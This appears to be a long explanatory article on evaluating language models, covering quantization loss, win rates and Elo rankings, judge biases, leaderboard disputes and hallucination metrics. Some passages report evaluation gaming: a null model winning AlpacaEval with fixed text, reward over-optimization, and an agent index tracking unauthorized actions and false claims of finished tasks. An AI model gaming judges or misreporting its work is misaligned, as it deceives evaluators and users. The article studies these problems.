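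Nikolić and colleagues explain the result by separating how many answers change from whether the changes help. Suppose a benchmark has *N* questions. Call the total number of flips the volume *V*, and let *f* be the share of them that are gains. Then there are *fV* gains and (1 − *f*)*V* losses. Subtracting the losses from the gains leaves *V*(2*f* − 1), so

$$\text{score}=\text{reference score}+\frac{V(2f-1)}{N}$$

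In an invented example with 1,000 questions, a compressed model gets 60 right that the original got wrong, and 65 wrong that the original got right. The volume of changes is 125, and *f*, the share that are gains, is 60/125, or 0.48. The score changes by 125 × (−0.04) / 1,000 = −0.005, a fall of half a percentage point, although 12.5% of the results have changed.

KL divergence mostly tracks the volume of flips. Among the near-original versions, its rank correlation with volume was +0.94 for Qwen and +0.55 for Devstral. Its correlations with the share of flips that were gains were −0.14 and −0.41, and neither was significant. In badly damaged versions, most flips are losses, so a measure of volume also predicts the score.

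Divergence was a poor predictor of correctness even on individual questions. When exactly one of two Qwen versions solved a programming problem, it was the version with the lower divergence on that problem only 42% to 49% of the time.

### Losses in facts, definitions and calculations

A compressed model can lose many more correct answers than it gains. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, studied four-bit rounding of activations, the intermediate values that a model computes as it runs. With the best settings, perplexity rose by 6% to 16%, while accuracy on questions that the models had to answer from memory fell by 10% to 23% of its original value. Each model lost 3 to 17 times as many correct answers as it gained. This is probably partly because the questions were open-ended, so a wrong answer that changed was less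 likely to become right by luck than on a multiple-choice test. The models were more likely to lose rare facts. A fact that none of the other models in the study knew was six to eight times as likely to be lost as one that they all knew.

Perplexity still put 33 of 34 pairs of settings in the right order for these questions. Sathyanarayanan and Xu included some deliberately poor settings, which are easier to tell apart than near-original versions, so this does not contradict the results for Qwen and Devstral. The ranking became less reliable when a few very large activations stretched the scale so far that many small ones rounded to zero. Rounding them to zero deletes part of the signal, which damaged the models' ability to retrieve information from the prompt more than random noise of the same size did.

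*Damage Predicts Recovery* compared six compression methods on financial tasks. Perplexity ranked them correctly by average performance loss on classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, but not by loss on numerical questions. The quantization method GPTQ had a lower perplexity than another, AWQ (7.49 against 7.62), but lost 5.5 percentage points on these questions, while AWQ lost 1.7. The original model's perplexity was 7.22, so both compressed versions might have passed a quick check. The largest losses came from pruning, which removes weights instead of rounding them.

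Even when perplexity clearly rises, the increase may not show what has gone wrong. Singh and colleagues asked models to define 429 rare words and, separately, to use them in sentences. At about 2.6 bits per weight, perplexity rose by 44.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and 47.6% for Granite-4.0-H-1B, a much smaller model, but Qwen lost only 3.6% of its correct definitions while Granite lost 43.6%. Granite still put the words into sentences almost as often as before, which makes the loss easy to miss. For example, the compressed Granite replied that "dirge", a mournful song, was not a recognized English word, then produced the sentence "We decided to take a dirge through Europe".

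Across nine sets of compressed files, the rise in perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the loss of definitions. One unusable file could also be identified from its perplexity, which was 21,797 compared with 9.04 for the original. The standard 4-bit files showed no significant loss of definitions for any model with at least a billion parameters, so the worst results come from much heavier compression than most users need.

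Perplexity can improve even when quantization degrades a model's features, the patterns of internal activity that researchers use to interpret it. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) reports that a 7-bit version of Gemma-2-2B had better perplexity than the original, although 18.7% of its active features had degraded. Users might never notice such a change, but a team that monitors a model through its features should check them again after quantization.

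### Divergence figures from different reports

Developers often publish the KL divergence of their compressed models, and readers may want to compare figures from two reports. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) tested how well such comparisons work, using 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. A flip in that paper is a change in the most probable next token, whether or not either token is correct.

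Flips grew roughly with the square root of KL divergence, so cutting the divergence to a quarter only about halves the number of flips. When two copies of one model were tested on the same text, the one with the lower divergence almost always had fewer flips. When the copies came from different models and were tested on different texts, the one with the lower divergence had more flips in about 11% of pairs. Both results leave out pairs with nearly equal flip rates. Whether a few tokens account for most of the divergence varies from one text to another, and this strongly affects the average.

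Felicio recommends reporting total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. It put only about 1% of the pairs from different models and texts in the wrong order, and its value was usually close to the flip rate. But it also cannot show whether the changes are harmful. Two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B had the same KL divergence and nearly the same flip rate on a set of mathematics problems, yet one lost 33.3 points of accuracy while the other gained 4.8.

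### A procedure for choosing a version

The sensible first step is to compute perplexity for the original model and every candidate on the same text, and reject the candidates with a large increase. No general cut-off exists, since a rise of about 45% accompanied very different losses in Qwen and Granite. A slightly lower perplexity or KL divergence is not a good reason to prefer one of the remaining candidates.

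The evaluator should then give the original model and each remaining candidate the same questions from the intended tasks, with the same prompts and settings. For each task, the evaluator should count the questions that only the candidate answers correctly and those that only the original does. A financial firm, for example, would count calculation and classification questions separately. Reading the questions that a candidate newly gets wrong can show whether they have something in common, such as rare terms or long tables.

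Chance alone will produce some difference between gains and losses. As a rough guide, the difference should exceed twice the square root of the number of flips to count as real. With the 125 flips in the invented example, that is about 22 questions, so a net loss of 5 could easily be chance. By the same calculation, a test of 1,000 questions could miss a real loss of 1 or 2 percentage points, so detecting losses of that size takes more questions.

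If a pruned model does much worse on one task, *Damage Predicts Recovery* suggests repeating the compression with examples of that task as calibration data, the sample text that many methods use to decide how to alter the weights. On numerical questions, this recovered 8.6 of the 18.3 points lost with one pruning method, but only 8.1 of the 40.8 points lost with another.

The test should use the exact file that will be deployed. Singh and colleagues compared two publishers' versions of Llama-3.2-1B at the same nominal compression level, and one lost 61% of its rare-word definitions and the other 44%.

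## Reading a win rate

Model B's invented win rate of 56% comes from 2,000 comparisons, and another 2,000 would have given a slightly different figure. If the comparisons are independent, a win rate *p* from *n* of them has an approximate 95% confidence interval of

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For Model B the square root is 0.0111, so the interval extends 2.2 points to either side, from 53.8% to 58.2%. It excludes 50%, so the judges' preference is unlikely to be due to luck.

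However, comparisons are often not independent. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations. Each model did 220 tasks three times, and three experts compared each result with a human professional's work. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, almost as many as Model B had, but on only 220 tasks. If the nine verdicts on each task always agreed, the margin of error would be about 6.6 points instead of 2.2. The real margin is somewhere in between, and a team can estimate it by resampling whole tasks instead of single verdicts.

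### From votes to a ranking

A win rate is enough to compare two models. A public ranking has to place dozens of them, and many pairs rarely or never meet. The usual solution is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor one rating. On the Elo scale, borrowed from chess, the probability that model *i* beats model *j* depends only on the difference between their ratings *s*:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(s_j-s_i)/400}}$$

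A program looks for the ratings that make the observed votes most probable. With only two models, inverting the formula gives the rating gap directly from the win rate. If Model A won all 880 comparisons that Model B did not win, Model B leads by 400 × log₁₀(0.56/0.44), or about 42 Elo points. The confidence interval corresponds to a lead of 27 to 57 points.

Only differences between ratings matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking that fixes one model, Llama 4 Maverick, at 1,000 points. In September 2025, GPT-5 Chat was first with 1,112.6 and Claude Opus 4.1 was second with 1,093.6. By the formula, with a 19-point lead, GPT-5 Chat would be expected to win about 53 of every 100 comparisons with Claude Opus 4.1.

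The Bradley-Terry model also predicts results for pairs of models that were never compared. If an invented Model C beat B 56% of the time, it would predict that C beats A 61.8% of the time. That prediction could be wrong if C beats B because it is better at programming and A is as good at programming as C. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the ratings are reliable only if the sample of comparisons is unbiased and a chain of comparisons connects every pair of models.

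### Trivial and catastrophic losses

A vote records which answer the judge preferred, but not by how much. B would have the same 42-point lead even if all its wins were narrow and all its losses were by wide margins.

Patwardhan and colleagues checked how bad such losses can be. They asked other experts to rate GPT-5's work on the tasks where experts had preferred the human's. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. Another 26% or so described work that was unfit for use but not dangerous. In 23%, the second expert disagreed with the first and preferred GPT-5's work. The remaining 48% or so described work that was acceptable but weaker than the human's.

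Suppose two models each lose 44% of their comparisons with the same rival. If 3% of the first model's losses are catastrophic and none of the second's are, the first will produce about 13 catastrophic answers in every 1,000 tasks, but the two win rates will be identical. A severity check like OpenAI's would still miss some dangerous errors, because the experts rated only the losses. An answer with a dangerous error can win if the judge overlooks the error or the other answer is worse. A team that worries about such errors needs to rate a sample of the wins too.

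A win rate also combines qualities that a buyer may want to judge separately. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in GDPval and was particularly strong on document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was particularly strong on following instructions and calculating correctly. Patwardhan and colleagues then prompted GPT-5 to check its files for errors and layout faults. With this prompt, the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

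### How little accuracy can move a vote

One chatbot was right and the other wrong on just 23% of the mathematical questions from LMArena that Jung and colleagues examined, and voters picked the right answer in 74% of those cases. Both chatbots were right on 67% of the questions, and voters still chose a winner in 56% of those cases.

Together, these figures limit how much a gain in accuracy can raise a win rate. In an invented test of 100 questions, the new model alone is right on 16 and the old model alone on 7, so the new one is 9 points more accurate. Voters choose the right answer in 74% of those 23 cases and the wrong one otherwise, and they split evenly on the other 77. The new model's win rate is then only 52.2%. Suppose instead that the two models are equally accurate, but voters slightly prefer the new one's style and choose it in 55% of the 77 cases. Its win rate would then be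 53.9%, so the slight preference for its style would raise the win rate more than the 9-point gain in accuracy did.

### Length, formatting and citations

Length is the best-documented source of bias. In Scale AI's data, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than the alternative won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Some of the longer answers' advantage may be deserved, since a longer answer can be more thorough.

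AlpacaEval gives cleaner evidence because the same model can write both the long and the short answers. Its judge model compares answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed opponent. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues tested the opponent, a version of GPT-4, against its own answers, which should give a score of 50%. It scored 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be verbose.

Dubois and colleagues also published a correction for length. They fitted a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model's identity, the difference in length and the prompt's difficulty, then calculated what the win rate would be if the lengths were equal. After this correction, the concise and verbose versions scored 41.9% and 51.6%, and the benchmark's rank correlation with votes on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

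Public rankings build the same idea into the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\sigma\big(\beta_i-\beta_j+\gamma\cdot\phi\big)$$

Here *σ* is the logistic function, *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ), and *β* is a model's rating before conversion to Elo points. *φ* lists the differences in style between the two answers, and *γ* is the estimated effect of each difference on voters. Scale AI uses differences in length, amount of formatting and loading time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose answers are often long, fell from first place to fourth when Scale AI adjusted for length alone. Voters also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, so an unadjusted win rate can favour the slower model. Scale AI suspects that people associate a longer wait with more careful work, but another difference between the models could explain the preference.

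Such a correction could change the conclusion about Model B. If its longer answers accounted for 30 points of its 42-point Elo lead, the remaining 12 points would correspond to a win rate of 51.7%. The interval would then run from about −3 to 27 points, so B might be no better than A.

Correcting for length can also remove too much. If B's answers are longer because they include a necessary warning, B deserves part of the 30 points. The regression adjusts for length whether the extra text is useful or padding. A team should therefore look at the win rate with and without the adjustment, and read some of the long answers if the two differ a lot.

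Even after adjustment for length and formatting, a win rate can reward features that only look like quality. Search Arena, a 2025 study by Miroyan and colleagues, collected about 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web. People tended to prefer answers with more citations, almost as strongly when the cited page did not support the claim as when it did. Voters who don't open the links can't tell whether the pages support the claims.

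### Judge models

Judge models are much cheaper than human judges, but they have their own biases, including sensitivity to the order of the answers. In a 2023 study, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on pairs of similar answers, presenting each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for only 65% of the pairs. The standard remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as ties.

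In 2024, a team led by Xiaosen Zheng tested a "null model" that returned the same fixed text whatever the prompt. It achieved a win rate of 86.5% on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval. A high score from a judge model is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the answers are even relevant. A person who read two of the null model's answers would notice the problem at once, so someone should read a sample of the winning answers before relying on the score.

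Judges built for a particular purpose can do better. Arena (called LMArena until January 2026) trained a model on millions of its users' votes and now uses it to give new models a provisional score before enough people have voted. For models released after April 2026, the provisional scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the scores from human votes. When two models were more than 10 points apart, the system picked the higher-rated one over 90% of the time.

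Those figures measure agreement with voters, so a judge that made all the same mistakes as the voters would score perfectly. For difficult work, there may be no clear standard to agree with. In GDPval, human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and the automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time.

### Choosing the best of many versions

Developers usually test more than one version of a model before releasing it. Suppose a team has ten equally good checkpoints, runs 2,000 comparisons for each and keeps the one with the highest win rate. On average, the highest of the ten results will be about 1.5 standard errors above the true value. Model B's standard error is 1.1 points, so if the team had chosen B this way, about 1.7 points of its 56% win rate would be due to luck. A new test would probably give a result closer to 54%.

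Companies could test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues accused the site of allowing this on a large scale, and counted 27 anonymous versions that Meta tested there shortly before it released Llama 4. To measure the effect, they entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

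Arena replied that the difference between the two copies was ordinary noise, because their confidence intervals, each about 20 points either way, overlapped. That is true, but a company exploits this noise when it publishes only its highest score. The main disagreement is about how much this raises the score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports its simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the simulated gain depends on how much the versions are assumed to vary, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

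Arena's figure is a plausible estimate of the effect of luck alone. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a rating is about 6 Elo points, and picking the top-rated of 50 equally good models would overrate it by about 2.25 standard errors on average, or 14 points. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking, and Arena was defending its product.

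Arena also argued, correctly, that the luck disappears as new votes arrive. But testing many versions also helps a company find the one that best suits Arena's voters, and new votes do not undo that. Arena considers this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help people find the best model. It is a benefit to a buyer whose users resemble those voters. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased versions, but a score that began in private testing counts as "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the release.

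### Over-optimization

Preference tuning is a much stronger form of optimization than choosing among versions, and with enough of it, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse. Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2022. They had a large "gold" model stand in for human judges, used its labels to train smaller "proxy" models, and then optimized a language model's answers for a proxy's score. Both scores rose at first, but then the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising.

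One of their methods was simply to generate *n* answers and keep the one that the proxy scored highest. The gold score followed a simple curve:

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}}$$

The quantity under the square root is the KL divergence between the selected answers and the original model's, so *d* measures how far selection has moved the output. *α* describes the initial improvement and *β* the growing damage from the proxy's errors. (This *β* is unrelated to the ratings above.) The gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). With invented values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 answers, and the gain is 1. Choosing the best of about 22,000 would give a gain of only 0.75, although the proxy's score would be higher.

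The decline happens because the proxy gives some answers too high a score. The highest-scoring of a few candidates is usually good, but as the number of candidates grows into the thousands, the highest-scoring one is more likely to be one of these overrated answers. With larger proxies trained on more data, the peak came later and was higher. The gold judge was also a model, so the experiment does not show where the peak would be for real people. A team can look for it by having people, or at least a judge that was not used in training, compare checkpoints from several stages of tuning.

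Singh, Nan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a mixture of data and increased the share that came from Chatbot Arena from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark of prompts from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a judge model, so the experiment does not show that the live ranking would move as much. That objection is fair, but the result is still relevant to teams whose main metric is a judge model's verdict on a fixed set of prompts.

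In April 2025 Arena explained that the version of Llama 4 Maverick in its live ranking was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", as quoted by Willison (2025). Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the publicly available version to the site. A win rate is of little use to a buyer who will get a different model. Tuning for preference can also affect how many false claims a model makes, so factuality needs a separate check.

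### The case for preferences

Despite these distortions, it is still worth asking people which answer they prefer. Fixed tests work best when a question has one correct answer, and much of what people want from a language model has no single correct answer. In GDPval, models produce work such as slide decks and spreadsheets, and experts took over an hour on average to grade each comparison. They considered structure, style and relevance as well as correctness, all of which would matter to someone who has to present the slides.

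Singh, Nan and colleagues criticize Chatbot Arena but credit it with covering open-ended uses that multiple-choice tests miss and with receiving new questions every day. Win rates also remain informative as models improve, because evaluators can switch to a stronger opponent, whereas a fixed test stops distinguishing between models once they all get nearly everything right.

Preferences also contain information about accuracy. Jung and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.71 between correctness and preference on mathematical questions. Minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it had the fourth-highest accuracy.

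In its description of a factuality ranking, Arena argues that formatting and prose are part of communicating well, and that the real concern is a polished answer that hides clear errors. It therefore prefers to measure the errors directly. This is the better approach where it is feasible, since a regression on length and headings can remove the credit for polish but cannot find the errors.

### Public rankings in late 2026

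Arena still bases its main text ranking on blind votes and the Bradley-Terry model, but it has added many corrections. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* page, which tracks the results, lists the style-controlled version as the default view in October 2026. The style adjustment goes back to LMSYS (2024), the group that created the site. The table shows the main changes since then, most of them from Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* and *Product Changelog*.

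| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Adjusts for answer length, headings, bold text and lists |
| July 2025 | Gives less weight to frequent pairings, and removes many repeated prompts and attempts to make a model reveal its identity |
| September 2025 | Removes votes from users with anomalous voting patterns, and marks some scores as preliminary |
| May 2026 | Includes votes from ordinary chats, and corrects them for a bias towards the left-hand answer and towards models from the same company as the earlier replies |
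| July 2026 | Offers a ranking that includes factual accuracy, and provisional scores from a judge model |

In August 2025, Arena stopped adjusting its ranking of search systems for style by default, because style affected votes differently there. It has also experimented with adjusting for emojis and emotional tone. Beside each model's rank, it now shows the best and worst ranks that the confidence intervals allow.

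Arena's factuality option departs furthest from pure preference. Arena samples pairs of answers, extracts the claims that can be checked on the web, and has search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison. If only one answer makes checkable claims, that answer ties if its claims are true overall and loses if they are false. A model therefore never loses a factual comparison by declining to answer, though it may well lose the human vote.

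The ratings then combine both sets of results, with factuality counting for 25%, but only if users switch this option on. As the weight on factuality increases, most of the models that people like best lose points, and Arena found only a weak positive correlation between preference and factuality. The option relies on automated fact-checking, which makes errors, but it measures factuality, which votes mostly don't capture.

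Arena has also moved beyond votes in ranking agents, which carry out tasks with tools. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes an agent ranking, launched in June 2026, that uses signs of success or failure in real sessions, such as whether the user downloads a file or has to try again. An index added in October tracks unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive claims to have finished a task.

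Its rivals differ mainly in who votes. Scale AI asks people to compare two answers during an ordinary conversation, and it ranks a model by how many others score clearly higher, with no overlap between their intervals. Under this rule, four models shared third place in September 2025. The French government runs a service that had collected over 250,000 votes by February 2026, and about 89% of its prompts are in French. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the service's Bradley-Terry ranking as "indicative rather than definitive". A firm with French customers may still learn more from it than from a mostly English ranking, since a model's position can change with the language.

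### What to ask about a reported win rate

A win rate depends partly on whether users, specialists or a judge model picked the winners, since each can miss different things. Even specialists can prefer a model that they often rate as harmful, as clinicians did in the medical comparisons. Careless votes mostly pull win rates towards 50%, which makes real differences look smaller. For example, Jung and colleagues found over 1,000 prompts on LMArena that were just greetings, such as "hi there", and people chose a winner in 79% of them.

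Judges can notice only the differences between models that the prompts reveal. About 30% of LMArena prompts concerned programming and AI development, and one question, about how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry", came up 205 times. A hospital or a law firm would learn more from testing models on a few hundred of its own questions, if nobody had used them to train or choose the model.

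The opponent matters because almost any model can look good against a weak one. Model B should be compared with Model A, since A is what users have now. A win rate against some older model cannot show whether B should replace A. The opponent should also run with the same settings and instructions it has in deployment.

A report of a win rate should give each model's average answer length and the win rate before and after any adjustment for length. If it gives only the adjusted figure, readers cannot tell how much the adjustment changed the result.

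How ties are counted can matter more than any of this. Ties made up 27.5% of the LMArena votes that Jung and colleagues studied, including votes that both answers were bad. Scale AI counts a tie as half a win. Patwardhan and colleagues count it as a full success when they report that 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's results were better than or as good as the human's. Two models that tied every time would score 50% by the first method and 100% by the second. The gap of 42 Elo points between Models A and B is correct only if A won all 880 comparisons that B did not win. If 200 of them had been ties, each worth half a win, B's win rate would have been 61% and its lead 78 points.

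## Checking whether answers are true

People who vote on which answer is better often miss false statements, and a false statement may barely change perplexity. To find out how often a model is wrong, an evaluator has to ask it questions with reliable reference answers and count the wrong answers. Accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, is not enough because it groups wrong answers with abstentions. A model that says "I don't know" lets the user look elsewhere, without the risk that they act on a false answer.

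### Right, wrong and abstained

Suppose Models A and B take the same test of 1,000 factual questions. The results are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 500 | 560 |
| Wrong | 200 | 360 |
| Abstained | 300 | 80 |
| Accuracy (right / all questions) | 50% | 56% |
| Error rate (wrong / all questions) | 20% | 36% |
| Hallucination rate (wrong / all questions not answered correctly) | 40% | 82% |

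B is 6 points more accurate than A, but it also gives 160 more wrong answers. It attempts 220 more questions and gets 60 more right, so in effect 27% of its extra answers are right.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −*c*. Then A scores 500 − 200*c* and B scores 560 − 360*c*. B is ahead only if 160*c* < 60, so the penalty for a wrong answer must be less than 0.375 times the reward for a right one.

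That is not true of legal research, though it may be true of gift ideas. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) cites a public tracker that had found 1,598 US court cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. One court imposed more than $110,000 in sanctions on lawyers who had cited 15 nonexistent cases. If a wrong answer loses three times as many points as a right one gains, A scores −100 and B scores −520. A model that declined every question would score zero, so under that scoring neither model should answer such questions unless someone checks the answers.

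The error rate measures how often a user gets a false answer. The hallucination rate measures how often the model gives a false answer instead of abstaining when it fails to produce the right one, and it can mislead on its own. A model with 900 right answers, 100 wrong ones and no abstentions has a hallucination rate of 100%, although its error rate is 10%, half of A's. A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of zero.

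### Why accuracy rewards guessing

If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a major reason models still state falsehoods after training. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, might still give "I don't know" a lower mark than a decent answer containing false claims. As an illustration, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

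In their account, the errors begin in pretraining. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already argued that a model which predicts text well should hallucinate even under ideal conditions. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, then by the later paper's estimate a base model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. A model with low perplexity can therefore still hallucinate. Further training could teach it to admit when it does not know, but it would then lose points on most benchmarks.

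Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model that has a probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

if it answers, and 0 if it abstains. The expression is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so the model should answer only when it is more confident than the threshold. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) The break-even cost of 0.375 in the invented example corresponds to a threshold of about 27%, which is also the share of B's extra answers that were right.

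The argument shows that guessing is the best strategy for a test-taker who wants the highest score, but not how much of real models' guessing comes from benchmarks. Preference tuning can also add false claims, even without an accuracy test. Users also sometimes want a guess. SWE-bench, one of the nine benchmarks, runs tests on software patches that models write. In a project with good tests, a wrong patch may waste only a few minutes, so it makes sense to reward the attempt.

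Kalai and colleagues accept that the penalty should ideally reflect the harm an error does in each application. They consider this impractical for public benchmarks and prefer explicit thresholds, even somewhat arbitrary ones. This is reasonable for a benchmark with many kinds of users, but a team testing its own product can choose a penalty that suits its users. They also concede that three categories are too few. A trivial error counts the same as a dangerous one, and a vague but true answer such as "sometime in autumn" doesn't fit naturally into any category.

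### Counting claims in a long answer

A biography or a medical explanation may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so a single verdict on the whole answer loses most of the information. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, scores each claim separately. For biographies it works as follows:

1. The model writes a biography of a named person.
2. A language model splits the text into atomic facts, short statements that each make one claim.
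3. An automatic checker retrieves relevant passages from Wikipedia and decides whether they support each fact.
4. The evaluator divides the number of supported facts by the total, then averages this share over all the biographies.

For example, the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won the Nobel Prize in Literature" contains three claims. The first two are true and the third is false, so the score is 67%.

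A model can raise its FActScore by saying less. If it had given only Curie's birthplace, it would have scored 100%. The original version therefore penalizes answers with fewer than ten facts. A better safeguard is to report the numbers of correct and wrong facts per answer beside the score. These counts still give a wrong drug dose the same weight as a wrong middle name. The checker can also mark a true claim as unsupported when Wikipedia does not mention it.

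### Preference tuning and false claims

In the invented example, the preference-tuned model gives more right answers and many more wrong ones. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in Llama 2 70B, a Meta model now long out of date. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers, then preference-tuned it. A judge model chose the preference-tuned version's answers over the earlier version's in 72.9% of comparisons. The table gives the average results for 183 biographies.

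| Version of Llama 2 70B | Correct facts | Wrong facts | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, with five examples in the prompt | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% |
| Fine-tuned on human-written answers | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| Then preference-tuned | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |
| Trained with FLAME in both stages | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% |

Preference tuning made the biographies 22% longer and added 3.5 correct facts and 8.2 wrong ones to each. The longer biographies are better only if a wrong fact does less than 0.43 times as much harm as a correct one does good. The first stage did even more damage, since it had already doubled the number of wrong facts. Comparing only the last two versions of a model can miss an earlier loss like this.

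The balance was different on 141 knowledge-heavy instructions from the FAVA collection, where preference tuning added 6.9 correct facts and only 1.0 wrong one per answer, which most users would accept. FActScore still fell from 54.4% to 52.9%, even though the share of correct facts across all answers rose from 45% to 51%. This can happen because FActScore calculates the share of correct facts in each answer and then averages those shares, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. In such a case, the counts of correct and wrong facts are more useful than the percentage.

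Lin and colleagues think the model learns to state things it has no information about. In a pilot study, they used preference tuning on a smaller Llama 2 model to favour biographies written with the help of a search system over the model's own. The search-assisted biographies were more accurate, but training on them raised the number of wrong facts from 23.7 to 34.9. The tuned model had learned to write in the same detail without the search results.

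FLAME avoids much of this. For instructions that call for facts, the first stage trains on answers that the pretrained model generated, so they mostly contain information it learned in pretraining. The second stage adds pairs of answers in which the preferred one has a higher share of claims that a fact-checker can support. The resulting model made 6.5 fewer errors per biography than the ordinary preference-tuned model and included slightly more correct facts. It also won 51.2% of comparisons with that model, so the improvement in factuality did not make its answers less appealing to the judge.

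A more recent study, *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), covers seven newer but fairly small models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored their answers for factuality from 0 to 10. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that scored below 5, so these rates are not comparable with those of Models A and B. Standard preference tuning raised the rate in five of the seven models, for example from 18.2% to 23.8% in Qwen2-7B. It lowered the rate in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B, which started with by far the highest rates, above 42%. Preference tuning therefore does not always make a model less factual, and a team has to measure the effect on its own model.

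Their remedy, F-DPO, modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method of preference tuning. DPO takes pairs of answers and trains the model to give the preferred one a higher probability, relative to the other, than it did before. The preferred answer may be false. Asked for the capital of Australia, people may choose a confident sentence about Sydney over the single word "Canberra". F-DPO labels every answer as factual or not and swaps the two answers in such a pair. It then uses the loss

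$$-\ln\sigma\big(\beta\,(m-\lambda\,\Delta h)\big)$$

Here *m* measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer, *β* sets how strongly the model responds to *m*, and *σ* is the logistic function. Δ*h* is 1 if only the preferred answer is factual and 0 otherwise. With *λ* at 100, the model has to favour the true answer much more strongly before the loss becomes small.

F-DPO gave a lower hallucination rate than standard DPO in all seven models, and a lower rate than the starting model in six. In the seventh, Gemma-2-2B, the rate rose from 9.8% to 11.6%. However, GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the results, which may have inflated the gains. Results on TruthfulQA, a test with reference answers, support at least part of the improvement. F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on one set of the test's multiple-choice questions from 50.0% to 58.5%.

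### Hallucination rates in late 2026

Current models can answer many factual questions correctly and still abstain on others. AA-Omniscience is a factual knowledge test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. In the November 2026 results that Voss reports, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2%, the lowest of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly.

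Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark with the definition of hallucination rate used for Models A and B. Under that definition, Carbon's 4.2% is a share of only the questions it did not get right. Those were at most 55% of the total, so Carbon gave false answers to no more than about 2.3% of all questions. Its result also weakens the idea that accuracy-only benchmarks force every model to guess.

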